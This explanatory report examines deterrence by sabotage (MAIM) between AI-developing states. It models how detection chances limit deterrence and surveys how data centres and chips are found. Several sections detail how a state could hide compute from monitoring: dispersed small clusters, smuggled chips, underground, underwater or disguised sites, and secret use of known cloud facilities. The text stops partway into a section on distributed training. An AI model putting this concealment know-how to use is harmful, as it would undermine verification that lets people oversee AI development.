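# How Hidden AI Projects Weaken Deterrence by Sabotage

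## Deterring rival AI projects by threatening to sabotage them

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed form of deterrence between states that develop advanced artificial intelligence. A state that seeks dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds, which is supposed to deter it from trying. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed MAIM in the March 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return.

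Critics replied within weeks, and the idea has since spread beyond specialists. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) reported on a call for the United States to prepare drills in response to China's AI development and to consider striking Chinese data centres. Such a strike would be preventive, meant to stop a future shift in power, whereas a pre-emptive strike responds to an attack that the striker thinks is imminent. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) notes that writers differ dramatically over how likely preventive conflict is. Much of the dispute over MAIM concerns observability, meaning how far a state can learn that a rival's project exists, where it is, what it does and how close it is to the point that calls for a response.

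### The threat, the red line and the ladder

The proposal defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain. A rival that built it and kept control of it might use superhuman AI scientists and engineers to develop weapons that undo nuclear deterrence. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to the critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) doubt that American assurances of peaceful use would comfort Russia. If the rival lost control of its superintelligence, everyone would be in danger, including its own allies, so even a state that trusted the rival's intentions would have a reason to interfere.

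It is debatable whether one country could get so far ahead. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney wrote in April 2025 that China was only about six months behind the United States, that it could probably steal the files containing a finished American model, and that hardened nuclear forces might survive whatever a superintelligence could devise. MAIM's defenders respond by pointing to the intelligence recursion, which is fully autonomous AI research in which many AI systems design their successors. If research suddenly ran at machine speed, a lead of a few months might become an enormous gap in capability.

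That is also why the recursion serves as MAIM's main example of a red line, the activity or capability that is supposed to trigger a response. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to need months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to notice and disrupt it. But in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), David Abecassis argues that a recursion might move too fast for any response, and that even if it didn't, a line drawn there would leave almost no margin for error. He also raises the problem of "salami slicing", in which AI systems take over research work bit by bit, so a developer can move from permitted to forbidden automation without any single step that would justify an attack.

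A maiming attack is any act meant to disable a rival's AI project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang arrange the possible responses to such a project on an escalation ladder that runs from espionage through covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks and kinetic (physical) attacks to broader hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Escalating in steps gives the rival a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether a milder measure is enough. Espionage does no damage to the project, but every later step depends on the intelligence it gathers. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other lesser sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. *Superintelligence Strategy* presents some version of this standoff as what will happen by default. *AI Governance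 to Avoid Extinction* (2025) accepts that it may be, but argues that the standoff would be stable only if each side had enough visibility and enough capacity for sabotage.

### Why the nuclear comparison only goes so far

MAIM has a state disable a rival's AI project before it has harmed anyone, based on a judgment about what the project will become. This differs from MAD, in which a state punishes an attack that has already begun and that nobody could overlook. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves liken MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme rather than to Cold War retaliation.

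*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the contrast in algebra. Let π be the chance that a nuclear first strike eliminates the enemy's arsenal, V the value of succeeding, D the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I a fixed cost of acting. The first strike is worth attempting only if

πV − (1 − π)D − I > 0, which means V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

The worse the retaliation, the larger the prize must be to justify a strike. The required prize grows without limit as secure retaliatory forces push π towards zero. The paper's model of an AI race has no second strike, so the expected harm from a disaster doesn't affect the decision to go ahead. MAIM can be read as an attempt to restore a penalty through sabotage beforehand rather than retaliation afterwards.

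Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work: an unmistakable red line, a visible attack, clear attribution, retaliatory forces that survive, retaliation that almost certainly succeeds, weapons that do not escape control, and a shared understanding of all this. They judge that MAIM lacks the red line, the visibility, the attribution and the shared understanding, and that the other three features are uncertain. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong test. They argue that a scheme that does not rely on retaliation does not need surviving retaliatory forces, and that the risk of sabotage can deter a developer who would never learn who was responsible.

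The reply resolves the problems of attribution and second strikes, but not visibility. It arguably makes visibility a harder problem, because a state waiting for missiles only has to see them, while a state that plans to act beforehand has to recognise an unfinished research project for what it is. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* treats "threshold observability" as one of the most obvious limits of the nuclear analogy. Strategists often assume that great powers will know how far their competitors have come and will identify the critical threshold before superintelligence arrives.

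Deterrence theory also separates denial from punishment. Denial persuades a rival that the action will fail, as when a state arms an ally against invasion. Punishment threatens a separate penalty, such as economic sanctions, that would leave the rival worse off even if the action succeeded. *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment* (Nakao, 2019) represents denial as a higher chance of defeating the aggressor's forces and punishment as greater harm to civilian life. Most of the MAIM ladder is denial, though the broader hostilities at the top are punishment.

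To stop a rival project from succeeding, known as deterrence by denial, a state must be able to find and reach the project's machines. To punish the rival, it needs to know only that the project exists and which government is behind it, so punishment is still possible when the machines are hidden. But Abecassis notes that strategists often consider credible denial more stable than punishment and less likely to escalate.

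### What the threatening state has to know

Abecassis compiles seven conditions for successful deterrence from Michael Mazarr's *Understanding Deterrence* and similar work. Only one mentions monitoring, but several others depend on it in practice.

| Condition | Dependence on observation |
|---|---|
| The rival cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line | Not direct; it depends on where the line lies |
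| The deterring state can monitor the red line | Complete |
| It can communicate the red line clearly | Partial: both sides need signs they would recognise |
| Its capability is credible | Strong: it cannot disable a site it has not found |
| Its will is credible | Partial: leaders who doubt their evidence may hesitate |
| The threatened cost outweighs the rival's possible gain | Strong: the rival discounts the cost by its chance of escaping notice |
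| The rival responds to costs and benefits | None |

Abecassis thinks MAIM's major flaw is its lack of clear red lines that states can monitor. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope the threat of sabotage will give states the leverage to demand transparency, including inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state would already need that transparency to know when to carry out the threat.

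MAIM's defenders reasonably argue that a threat can deter even if its threshold is vague. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and Hendrycks and Khoja observe that no rival seems eager to find out where the limit lies. But everyone would notice a collapsed power grid, so only the threshold is uncertain in that example. A vague threshold does not help a state that cannot tell whether anything has happened.

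"Monitoring the red line" also treats four kinds of knowledge as one. The first two are knowing that a project exists and knowing where it is, without which a state can't target it. Both are largely questions about physical things, because frontier AI needs a lot of compute (the processing power used to train and run models, or the chips that supply it), and chips occupy buildings and draw electricity. The search can fail if a project uses hidden compute, meaning chips or data centres that a rival does not know about or known ones secretly put to another use.

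The state must then know what the project is for. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing to build superintelligence, when the chips are for a nationwide cloud computing service. The analysts are right about the hardware but still raise a false alarm. Finally, the state must know how close the project is to the red line. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a foreign government could judge this reliably even if development happened in the open. An error here can lead to either a false alarm or a missed project, one whose danger nobody recognised in time.

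This knowledge deters a rival only if the rival believes that the other side has it. A state with excellent spies but a reputation for poor ones may be able to sabotage a project, but it will not have discouraged the rival from pursuing it. The threat also fails if the rival is overconfident about its own secrecy. A government can make its abilities known by revealing how it learned of a data centre, but this teaches the rival what to conceal next.

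### How likely detection must be

A simple calculation shows how much deterrence depends on detection. *Deterrence theory*, an overview of the field, gives the general rule that a threat works when the threatened harm, multiplied by the probability that the attacker suffers it, exceeds the benefit of the action multiplied by its probability of success. For a hidden AI project, let q be the chance that a rival state detects it in time, and s the chance that sabotage then works. Let G be the developer's gain if the project succeeds and K its loss if sabotage succeeds, both measured against holding back.

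The developer loses K with probability qs and gains G with probability 1 − qs. Going ahead is a bad bet only if

qsK > (1 − qs)G, which rearranges to qs > G / (G + K).

Suppose that success is worth 10 and successful sabotage costs 1. Then qs must exceed 10/11, or about 0.91. A detection chance of one half cannot deter such a developer however good the sabotage is, because qs can never rise above 0.5. Nor would perfect detection be enough if sabotage worked only nine times in ten. The requirement falls as the cost rises:

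| Cost of sabotage (K), with G = 10 | qs must exceed | Detection chance needed if sabotage works 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | Out of reach |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 40 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured G or K. But there is reason to think K is small if the threat is confined to the AI project. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, point out that a state that halts its own AI programme loses essentially what it would lose to sabotage, the programme itself. If a state loses as much by giving up as by getting caught, it has little to lose by trying. The obvious way to raise K is to threaten something besides the project, and Abecassis concludes that MAIM would probably have to rely on such punishment. Poor detection therefore pushes the threatening state towards the most dangerous part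 of the escalation ladder.

Fear of a rival also makes a developer harder to deter. A government that expects a rival to dominate it unless it reaches superintelligence first will count avoiding that domination as part of its gain. Raising G from 10 to 20 in the first example raises the requirement from 0.91 to 0.95. Risk aversion has the opposite effect. As Abecassis acknowledges, a cautious leadership might decline a gamble that is worth taking by this calculation.

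The dispute about the speed of a recursion matters here because speed affects q, the chance of detecting the project. If a state had an independent 10% chance of detecting a project in each month that it ran, the chance of finding it would be about 27% over three months, 72% over a year and 92% over two years. Fairly mediocre intelligence work could therefore be enough to deter a long recursion, while deterring a short one would require almost continuous surveillance of the laboratory. Even the two-year figure overstates the chance of stopping the project, because a discovery in the final month may leave no time to act.

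The inequality treats success and failure as the only outcomes. Hendrycks and Khoja reasonably object that a threat can be useful without stopping a determined rival. It may steer developers away from especially risky methods, such as a recursion, or force them to divert resources from research to protection. A rival that hardens its projects and refuses every demand for transparency also reveals something about its intentions. These benefits are real, but slowing and exposing a race is less than the deterrence that the name MAIM implies.

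### MAIM as a prediction and as a recommendation

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (December 2025), Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates the probability of each step by which deterrence could slow AI development. He treats the United States as the leader and China as the potential saboteur, though he thinks the logic would hold for other pairs of rivals. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it will take maiming actions that delay American development by at least six months. If China takes those actions, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three probabilities gives his estimate of about a 25% chance that these dynamics will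 slow AI development by at least six months.

Delaney's 70% estimate is one analyst's judgment, and it measures something different from the inequality. If a developer went ahead undeterred, was attacked and lost a year, the estimate would count that as a delay due to MAIM. Even so, it rests partly on his expectation that China will observe American progress closely, helped by weak security at American laboratories. He concedes that an algorithmic breakthrough might take Beijing by surprise.

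Delaney calls the prediction "descriptive MAIM" and distinguishes it from "normative MAIM", the recommendation that states should try to bring about such a standoff and make it more stable. *Superintelligence Strategy* defended both, and Wildeford and Delaney had complained that it blurred the two. In a comment under their article, someone writing as one of the paper's authors accepted that the paper could have been clearer. The commenter restated the recommendation as saying that states should keep their AI projects vulnerable to one another even if technical change makes the projects easier to hide or protect.

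A reader can accept the prediction that sabotage is likely and still reject the advice. Someone who fears nuclear escalation above all might want to discourage sabotage, while someone who thinks safe superintelligence is impossible without a long pause might welcome the delay despite the danger. For Delaney, the choice depends on how bad the reader thinks a nuclear war would be, how hard they think it is to make AI safe, and how much they mind sharing the future with China. He is firmer about concealment, arguing that even an established standoff might end with one country attempting a secret breakout. Whether the standoff lasts for years depends crucially on verification, the agreed ways for states to check one another's compliance. Without verification, each side has a reason to defect before the other does.

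## How data centres and chips are found, and how they can be hidden

A country attempting a secret breakout would need to house many chips, which turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. A building full of them needs heavy power lines and large cooling machines. Most methods of finding compute involve detecting this equipment, or the paperwork and people involved in any big construction project. These methods are good for locating large sites and estimating their size, but much less useful for determining who uses a site and for what.

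### Satellite and thermal imagery

The most detailed public account of how AI data centres are found is *Methodology* by Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that maps them from satellite images and public documents. Three features together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment on the roof or around the walls, rows of backup diesel generators, and an electrical substation nearby. The cooling equipment is the most revealing because analysts can also use it to estimate roughly how much power the computers draw. They identify the type of equipment, count the units and measure the fans, then use the specifications of similar products to estimate how much heat it could remove. For one Google building in Omaha with seven cooling towers, this method gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly the figure stated in a permit.

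The estimates are usually less exact than that. Product specifications suggest that the true capacity could be anywhere from half to double the estimate, although in the cases Epoch AI could check, its figures fell between 77% and 118% of the reference value. Misidentifying the equipment causes larger errors. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

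All of these measurements are of sites that analysts had already found. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study from the Federation of American Scientists, concludes that ordinary satellite images are good for following construction but poor for discovering data centres, because even a very large hall can look like a generic industrial building. Images taken before the roof goes on can show where the racks of chips will stand, so a state that watches a site from the beginning learns more than one that finds it after it is built.

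Epoch AI usually starts its search for a data centre with a news story, a permit or a company announcement. For example, its researchers read that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings because they looked like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. With a secret project, researchers would have no news story to start from, and the buildings might have an unfamiliar design.

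Visible-light images also can't show whether the machines are running. Thermal images might, since data halls, chillers and substations all give off heat, and Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal drone footage to work out when a site has started up. Drones are little help over a hostile country, but HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, takes thermal images with a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. FAS expects this to be enough to make out useful detail, but leaves the testing to future research. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends infrared images especially as a complement to inspections of suspect sites. Thermal imagery is promising, but there is little public evidence that it works as a search tool.

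### Electricity, permits and company records

A data centre draws a large, steady load day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less power at night. Utility records can therefore point to a possible data centre, but paper mills, chip factories, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce international AI agreements, cites an American government count of 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 MW, some of them as large as 500 MW. A foreign government also has to obtain the records, and a project that generates its own power may not appear in them.

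Permits give more detail. American data centre developers normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may include blueprints, the number of buildings, the address and the owner's name. Many local governments put these documents online. Practice varies within the United States and far more abroad, and a government running a secret project could withhold the documents.

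Companies also disclose information, but it is not always accurate. In April 2025 the developer of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete, but FAS found that images from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. At Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, the AI company xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs from a chartered aeroplane showed 35. Imagery revealed the discrepancy in both cases, which is a good reason to use it alongside company announcements and permits. Neither source reveals much about who is using a data centre, because AI developers often rent space and chips from cloud companies on terms that both sides keep secret.

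### Counting the chips

Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, so analysts can estimate total output from sales and financial reports, then work out who bought the chips. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which 15.7 million can be traced to an owner. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese owners and 3.36 million to smaller known companies and unknown buyers.

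Koopmanschap and Barten call these units chips, but they appear to be H100-equivalents. This measure converts different chips into a number of Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip. One newer chip can equal two or more H100s, so the two counts can differ. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives the same Epoch AI total as about 20 million H100-equivalents.

Knowing who owns the chips does not reveal where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten also report that Epoch AI had located facilities holding only 15% of the total. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* dates that figure to November 2025, when Epoch AI had just published a map of a little over a dozen sites, so it does not show that the other 85% was hidden. By September 2026 the map covered an estimated 44% of global AI compute across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. On 3 December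 2026 Epoch AI put coverage at 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. A small research group had roughly tripled its coverage in about a year using mostly public sources, and an intelligence service could presumably do better. But most of the sites are in the United States, where permits and press coverage are plentiful.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough ceiling on the largest hidden cluster. That ceiling is not very firm, because the ownership data do not explicitly model chips smuggled into China, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership. A chip listed under one company's name may therefore be in another country. Chips can also be used for secret work while they remain with their registered owner.

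There is a good argument for tracking chips rather than buildings. Fewer than 20 factories make AI chips, while hundreds or thousands of data centres might need checking, most of them with no AI chips inside, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). However, that paper is about countries that have agreed to let others count their chips. States that rely on threats of sabotage have no such agreement and would have to work out the number of chips from outside.

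### Human sources and intercepted signals

People who work at a site may know its purpose, which overhead photographs cannot show. Scher and Thiergart judge whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective, and useful for checking many kinds of claim, but this again assumes some cooperation from the country concerned. In a closed state, the equivalent source is a recruited spy or a defector, and one who only helped construct the building may not know what the computers will be used for. Small projects are harder to penetrate because fewer people know about them.

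Intercepted communications are of limited use. Thousands of chips training a model together exchange enormous amounts of data, but Koopmanschap and Barten explain that this traffic stays on the cluster's internal network. Only occasional transfers, such as dataset downloads, reach the outside, and the operator can eliminate even these by disconnecting the cluster from the internet. Seismic, acoustic and electromagnetic sensors can pick up compressors and electrical equipment, sometimes underground, but someone has to place them close to the site, so they can be used to confirm a suspicion but not to search a whole country. Spying on the developer's own laboratory could reveal more about what a cluster is for than any of these methods.

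### Where detection starts to fail

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but might miss smaller ones. The difference is in the cooling equipment, because cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. A data centre of that power can fit into about 2,000 square metres. Very few American commercial buildings that small have a cooling tower, so one that does stands out. Below the threshold, a data centre can use the same cooling equipment as a hotel.

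| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Visible cooling | Where else it appears | Data centres of all kinds above this power, worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly much larger buildings | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor units beside a 12-metre container | 43% of American commercial buildings | 10,000 to 30,000 |

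The 10 MW figure comes from a single test. An image classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it. The largest of those four drew 3.2 MW, so the real threshold for this method could lie anywhere between 3.2 and 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the test doesn't establish the smallest detectable site and that intelligence agencies may have better tools.

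The standard data centre of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services, is a counterexample above the 10 MW threshold. Epoch AI reports that it has no obvious cooling fans outside but can house tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium AI chips. That many chips would probably draw well over 10 MW, and nobody was trying to disguise the building. Epoch AI expects the design to become less viable as chips produce more heat per rack. For now, the claim that detection is reliable above 10 MW is best read as applying only to data centres with conventional cooling.

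### Too large and too hot to hide?

People usually answer worries about concealment by saying that nobody could hide a frontier data centre. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first in November 2026, with about 1,037 MW available to its computing equipment. The city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. The detection threshold of 10 MW is about 1% of New Carlisle's capacity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, says that large data centres also have distinctive heat signatures and that even free satellite images show the transmission lines that feed users of this much power. It says that probably no large data centre now runs on buried lines.

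This is convincing evidence that a foreign state would notice a large facility, but less convincing evidence that it would know what the facility was. Aluminium smelters and desalination plants need about as much power as data centres. The same treaty commentary suggests inspecting every aluminium smelter to make sure that nobody has secretly converted one into a data centre, which would be unnecessary if images alone could tell them apart.

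Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. A site of 100,000 would be small compared with today's largest data centres, but it would have matched the record for a single data centre in September 2024, when Colossus had just opened, by Epoch AI's count. There is no agreed figure for a project of strategic size, and a dangerous one may need less compute than the largest sites have, but 100,000 H100-equivalents is a reasonable yardstick for judging whether a hiding place could hold such a project.

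More efficient chips make a given amount of compute easier to hide. Scher and Thiergart cite a roughly 1.6-fold yearly improvement in computing performance per watt. At that rate, compute that needs 100 MW today would need about 39 MW in two years and 10 MW in five, with correspondingly smaller cooling equipment and power lines. In five years, a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be small enough that satellite detection becomes doubtful.

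Chips already differ widely in how much power they need for the same compute. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia supports 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW, or about 2.1 kilowatts each. Epoch AI puts that at 7% of the compute of Colossus 2, a newer site in Tennessee with about 946 MW, which implies roughly 0.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent there. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would therefore need about 210 MW with Huawei's chips and about 80 MW with those at Colossus 2. A Chinese project trying to stay small would have strong reason to prefer smuggled American chips.

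The reply holds for openly built sites of several hundred megawatts. It becomes doubtful at around 100 MW if a capable state tries to disguise the site, and it offers little reassurance at 10 MW.

### Combining methods against a builder who is hiding

No intelligence service would rely on satellites alone. If one method finds a site with probability d₁ and another finds it with probability d₂, and the methods fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

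1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂).

With d₁ = 0.6 for imagery and d₂ = 0.5 for electricity data, this gives 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. That exceeds the 0.74 needed to deter the developer in the earlier example, where sabotage worked 90% of the time and caused the developer a loss equal to half the value of success.

Koopmanschap and Barten treat imagery and power monitoring as independent. This is fair for sites that nobody is hiding, since clouds that block imagery don't affect a utility's records. But a builder who wants to hide a data centre knows about both methods and can choose a site that defeats both. A data centre inside a former smelter has the transmission lines and steady load that an analyst expects to find there. If the builder also hides the cooling equipment, both methods fail for the same reason.

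If the two methods aren't independent, their individual chances of detection guarantee only that the combined chance is at least as high as that of the better method. In the example, the combined chance could be as low as 0.6, which no longer meets the threshold. Adding a third method that looks for the same equipment might not help either.

Hiding a project from one detection method can also make it easier to find by another. Generating power on site keeps a project out of utility records, but gas turbines have distinctive exhaust stacks, and the extra turbines at Colossus were visible from the air. A builder has to hide from every method at once, and a single mistake can reveal the project. It is therefore probably better to combine methods that depend on different things, such as imagery with human sources or chip accounting, than two that both depend on power and heat.

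### Many small sites and diverted chips

A state could stay under the threshold by splitting its chips among small clusters. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 AI chips if it already had the chips. Each cluster would need about 6 MW, similar to 5,500 American homes. Twenty clusters would hold 100,000 chips, although whether chips so far apart can train a single model is a separate technical question.

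Suppose a secret project is spread across 20 sites, and a rival has a 10% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance that it finds at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, but on average it will find only two. The rival would probably learn that the project existed and still be unable to stop it by sabotage. It might do better if the sites shared suppliers or staff, since the first discovery could then lead to others. Otherwise, its remaining option would be punishment.

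A secret project could get its chips from smugglers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents (90% confidence interval: 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total. Publicly alleged cases add up to almost 300,000. In one, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted about 86,000 across Megaspeed's sites.

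The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes a detection rate between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. A second calculation, based on the number of sellers in China's grey market and the volumes they handle, gives a similar but even less certain total. Investigators have already caught most of the trade if the true figure is near the bottom of the range, but if it is near the top, smuggling has brought more AI compute into China than legal imports and domestic production combined.

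Once a chip is smuggled, records no longer show who has it, but it still gives off just as much heat. Running all 660,000 H100-equivalents in one place would take more than 500 MW, even at Colossus 2's efficiency. One project could not easily gather them all, because the trade is split among many sellers and buyers. Some vendors described orders of 200 or 300 chips at a time, though a few deals have run to thousands. According to ChinaTalk, Nvidia would not service large clusters of smuggled chips, so their owners would have to do their own repairs. A state could plausibly collect 100,000 H100-equivalents this way, particularly with newer chips that each count for more than one, but it would still need somewhere to run them.

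### Underground, underwater and in disguise

Proponents of MAIM argue that moving data centres underground would be slow and costly. This argument has some force because the industry moves quickly. The largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, and the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. If digging added 14 months, the record would quadruple in the meantime at that rate. The builders would also have to dispose of the rock, bring in power and remove the heat without attracting attention.

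The argument is weaker if the state already has a suitable mine or bunker, started years ago, or wants 100,000 H100-equivalents rather than a record-sized cluster. Power need not come from the grid. Scher and Thiergart note that the United States has at least 100 naval reactors, each producing tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity. They think it would be feasible but not easy for a state to secretly set up hundreds of megawatts for a project spread across multiple sites.

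*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could train a model on the seabed using 100,000 H100-equivalents. The cluster would need 150 to 200 MW, which existing undersea cables could easily carry, and seawater would cool it. Its 75 to 100 sealed pods, of about 2 MW each, would be spread over 2 to 9 hectares. Microsoft's best-known underwater experiment, off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, used a single 0.24 MW pod.

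Maintenance is the main obstacle to hiding a data centre underwater. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have about one every half hour. On land a technician can reseat a cable or swap a part, but with today's underwater designs a ship has to lift the whole pod. A state could install many spare parts and connections in advance, and Teague and colleagues think a well-resourced state could make this work if it cared about secrecy and not about cost or delay.

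Once running, an underwater data centre would be very hard to find. In most coastal currents, a site about 35 metres deep would warm the surface by less than the natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5 °C. A listening device would have to come within roughly 5 to 20 kilometres, which usually means inside the rival's territorial waters, and it would pick up the same electrical hum that wind farms and pumping stations make. Satellite cameras and radar can't detect the pods.

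An underwater data centre would be hard to build secretly. Only about 60 ships in the world can lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can handle the power cables it would need. The pressure vessels would come from a small number of shipyards that are visible to satellites, and repair ships would have to return repeatedly. An underwater site is also easy to sabotage without it being clear who did it, as the 2022 attacks on the Nord Stream gas pipelines showed, so it is an odd choice for a developer worried about maiming attacks.

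Teague and colleagues conclude that underground sites and ordinary-looking industrial buildings are more likely hiding places. They consider the industrial disguise the easiest, because equipment can arrive in normal shipments and nobody wonders why people work there. Such a site might be easier to detect once it is set up than a cluster on the seabed, but nobody has a reason to look at it. At 100,000 H100-equivalents, a converted factory that already has a heavy power connection seems the most practical place for a purpose-built secret site. At ten times that size, the power use and heat would be hard to explain in all but a few kinds of industrial plant.

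### Secret use of known data centres

A project of strategic size could more easily hide in a publicly known data centre. It would need no new building or power line, and it would produce no unexplained heat. A government could take over part of a commercial cloud, or order a company to run a secret project under the name of an ordinary one. This method has no obvious upper limit on size, since it would work as well at 1,000 MW as at 10 MW. However, a large civilian site has staff, customers and suppliers, some of whom may notice that a lot of capacity has become unavailable.

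Even in ordinary business, the outside of a data centre reveals little about who is using it or for what. Epoch AI's data lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the original Colossus site, but Anthropic, a competing AI developer, as its user. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes a separate effort to estimate who uses compute, rather than who owns it. The estimates cover five leading developers and give each company's total capacity for research, training and serving customers. Even a good estimate of that total would not show which job was running in a particular hall on a particular day.

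ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese users can rent remote access to about 1 million H100-equivalents in data centres outside China (range 600,000 to 1.8 million), more than they get from any other source. It calls this figure the largest uncertainty in its count. It also doubts that the rented chips are suitable for large training runs because of long-distance communication delays, though a reader replied that these should not stop a run that takes place entirely inside one foreign data centre. If the reader is right, a secret Chinese project could use an American company's data centre in Malaysia, and a saboteur would have to attack a third country to stop it.

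When a hidden project uses a known data centre, a rival could disable the site at short notice, because its location is public and its power supply is visible from space. But satellite images, permits and electricity records would not show which of dozens of similar sites to attack.

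## Training one model across many sites

A state that splits its chips among twenty small clusters gains little unless those clusters can train the same model together. Until recently they could not have done this efficiently, and nearly all large training runs took place inside single data centres. Distributed training, which means training one model on chips in several places, has since become practical. Leading developers now train models across their own data centres, and smaller groups have trained fairly large models over ordinary internet connections.

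### Why chips have had to be close together

In each step of training a language model, the chips process a batch of text and calculate a gradient, which lists a small adjustment to each of the model's parameters (the numbers that training changes) to improve its predictions. To speed this up, a developer gives each of several groups of chips a copy of the model and divides the batch among them. The groups average their gradients and apply the same adjustments, so the copies stay identical. No group can start the next step until the average arrives. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* describes chips updating each other several times a second, which is why developers have traditionally put them in one building.

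The amount of data is enormous. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) takes the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. If each entry in the gradient takes 32 bits, and each site sends its own gradient and receives the combined one, then the data crossing a site's connection in every step amount to

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ≈ 43 trillion bits, or about 5.4 terabytes.

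A typical household connection uploads about 60 megabits per second, so one exchange would take about eight days. The model needed roughly 235,000 steps, so the whole run would last about 5,000 years. To finish each exchange in ten seconds, a site would need about 4.3 terabits per second, roughly 70,000 times the household speed.

### Training alone and merging later

Sites can also exchange data less often. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, and many later methods build on it. Every site starts from the same copy of the model and trains alone for many steps on its own share of the data. The developer then works out how far the copies have moved on average. For M sites this is

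Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_start − θ_m),

where θ_start stands for the parameters all the sites began with and θ_m for those that site m has reached. The developer treats Δ as the gradient of one very large step, updates the shared model with it, and sends the result back to every site for the next round.

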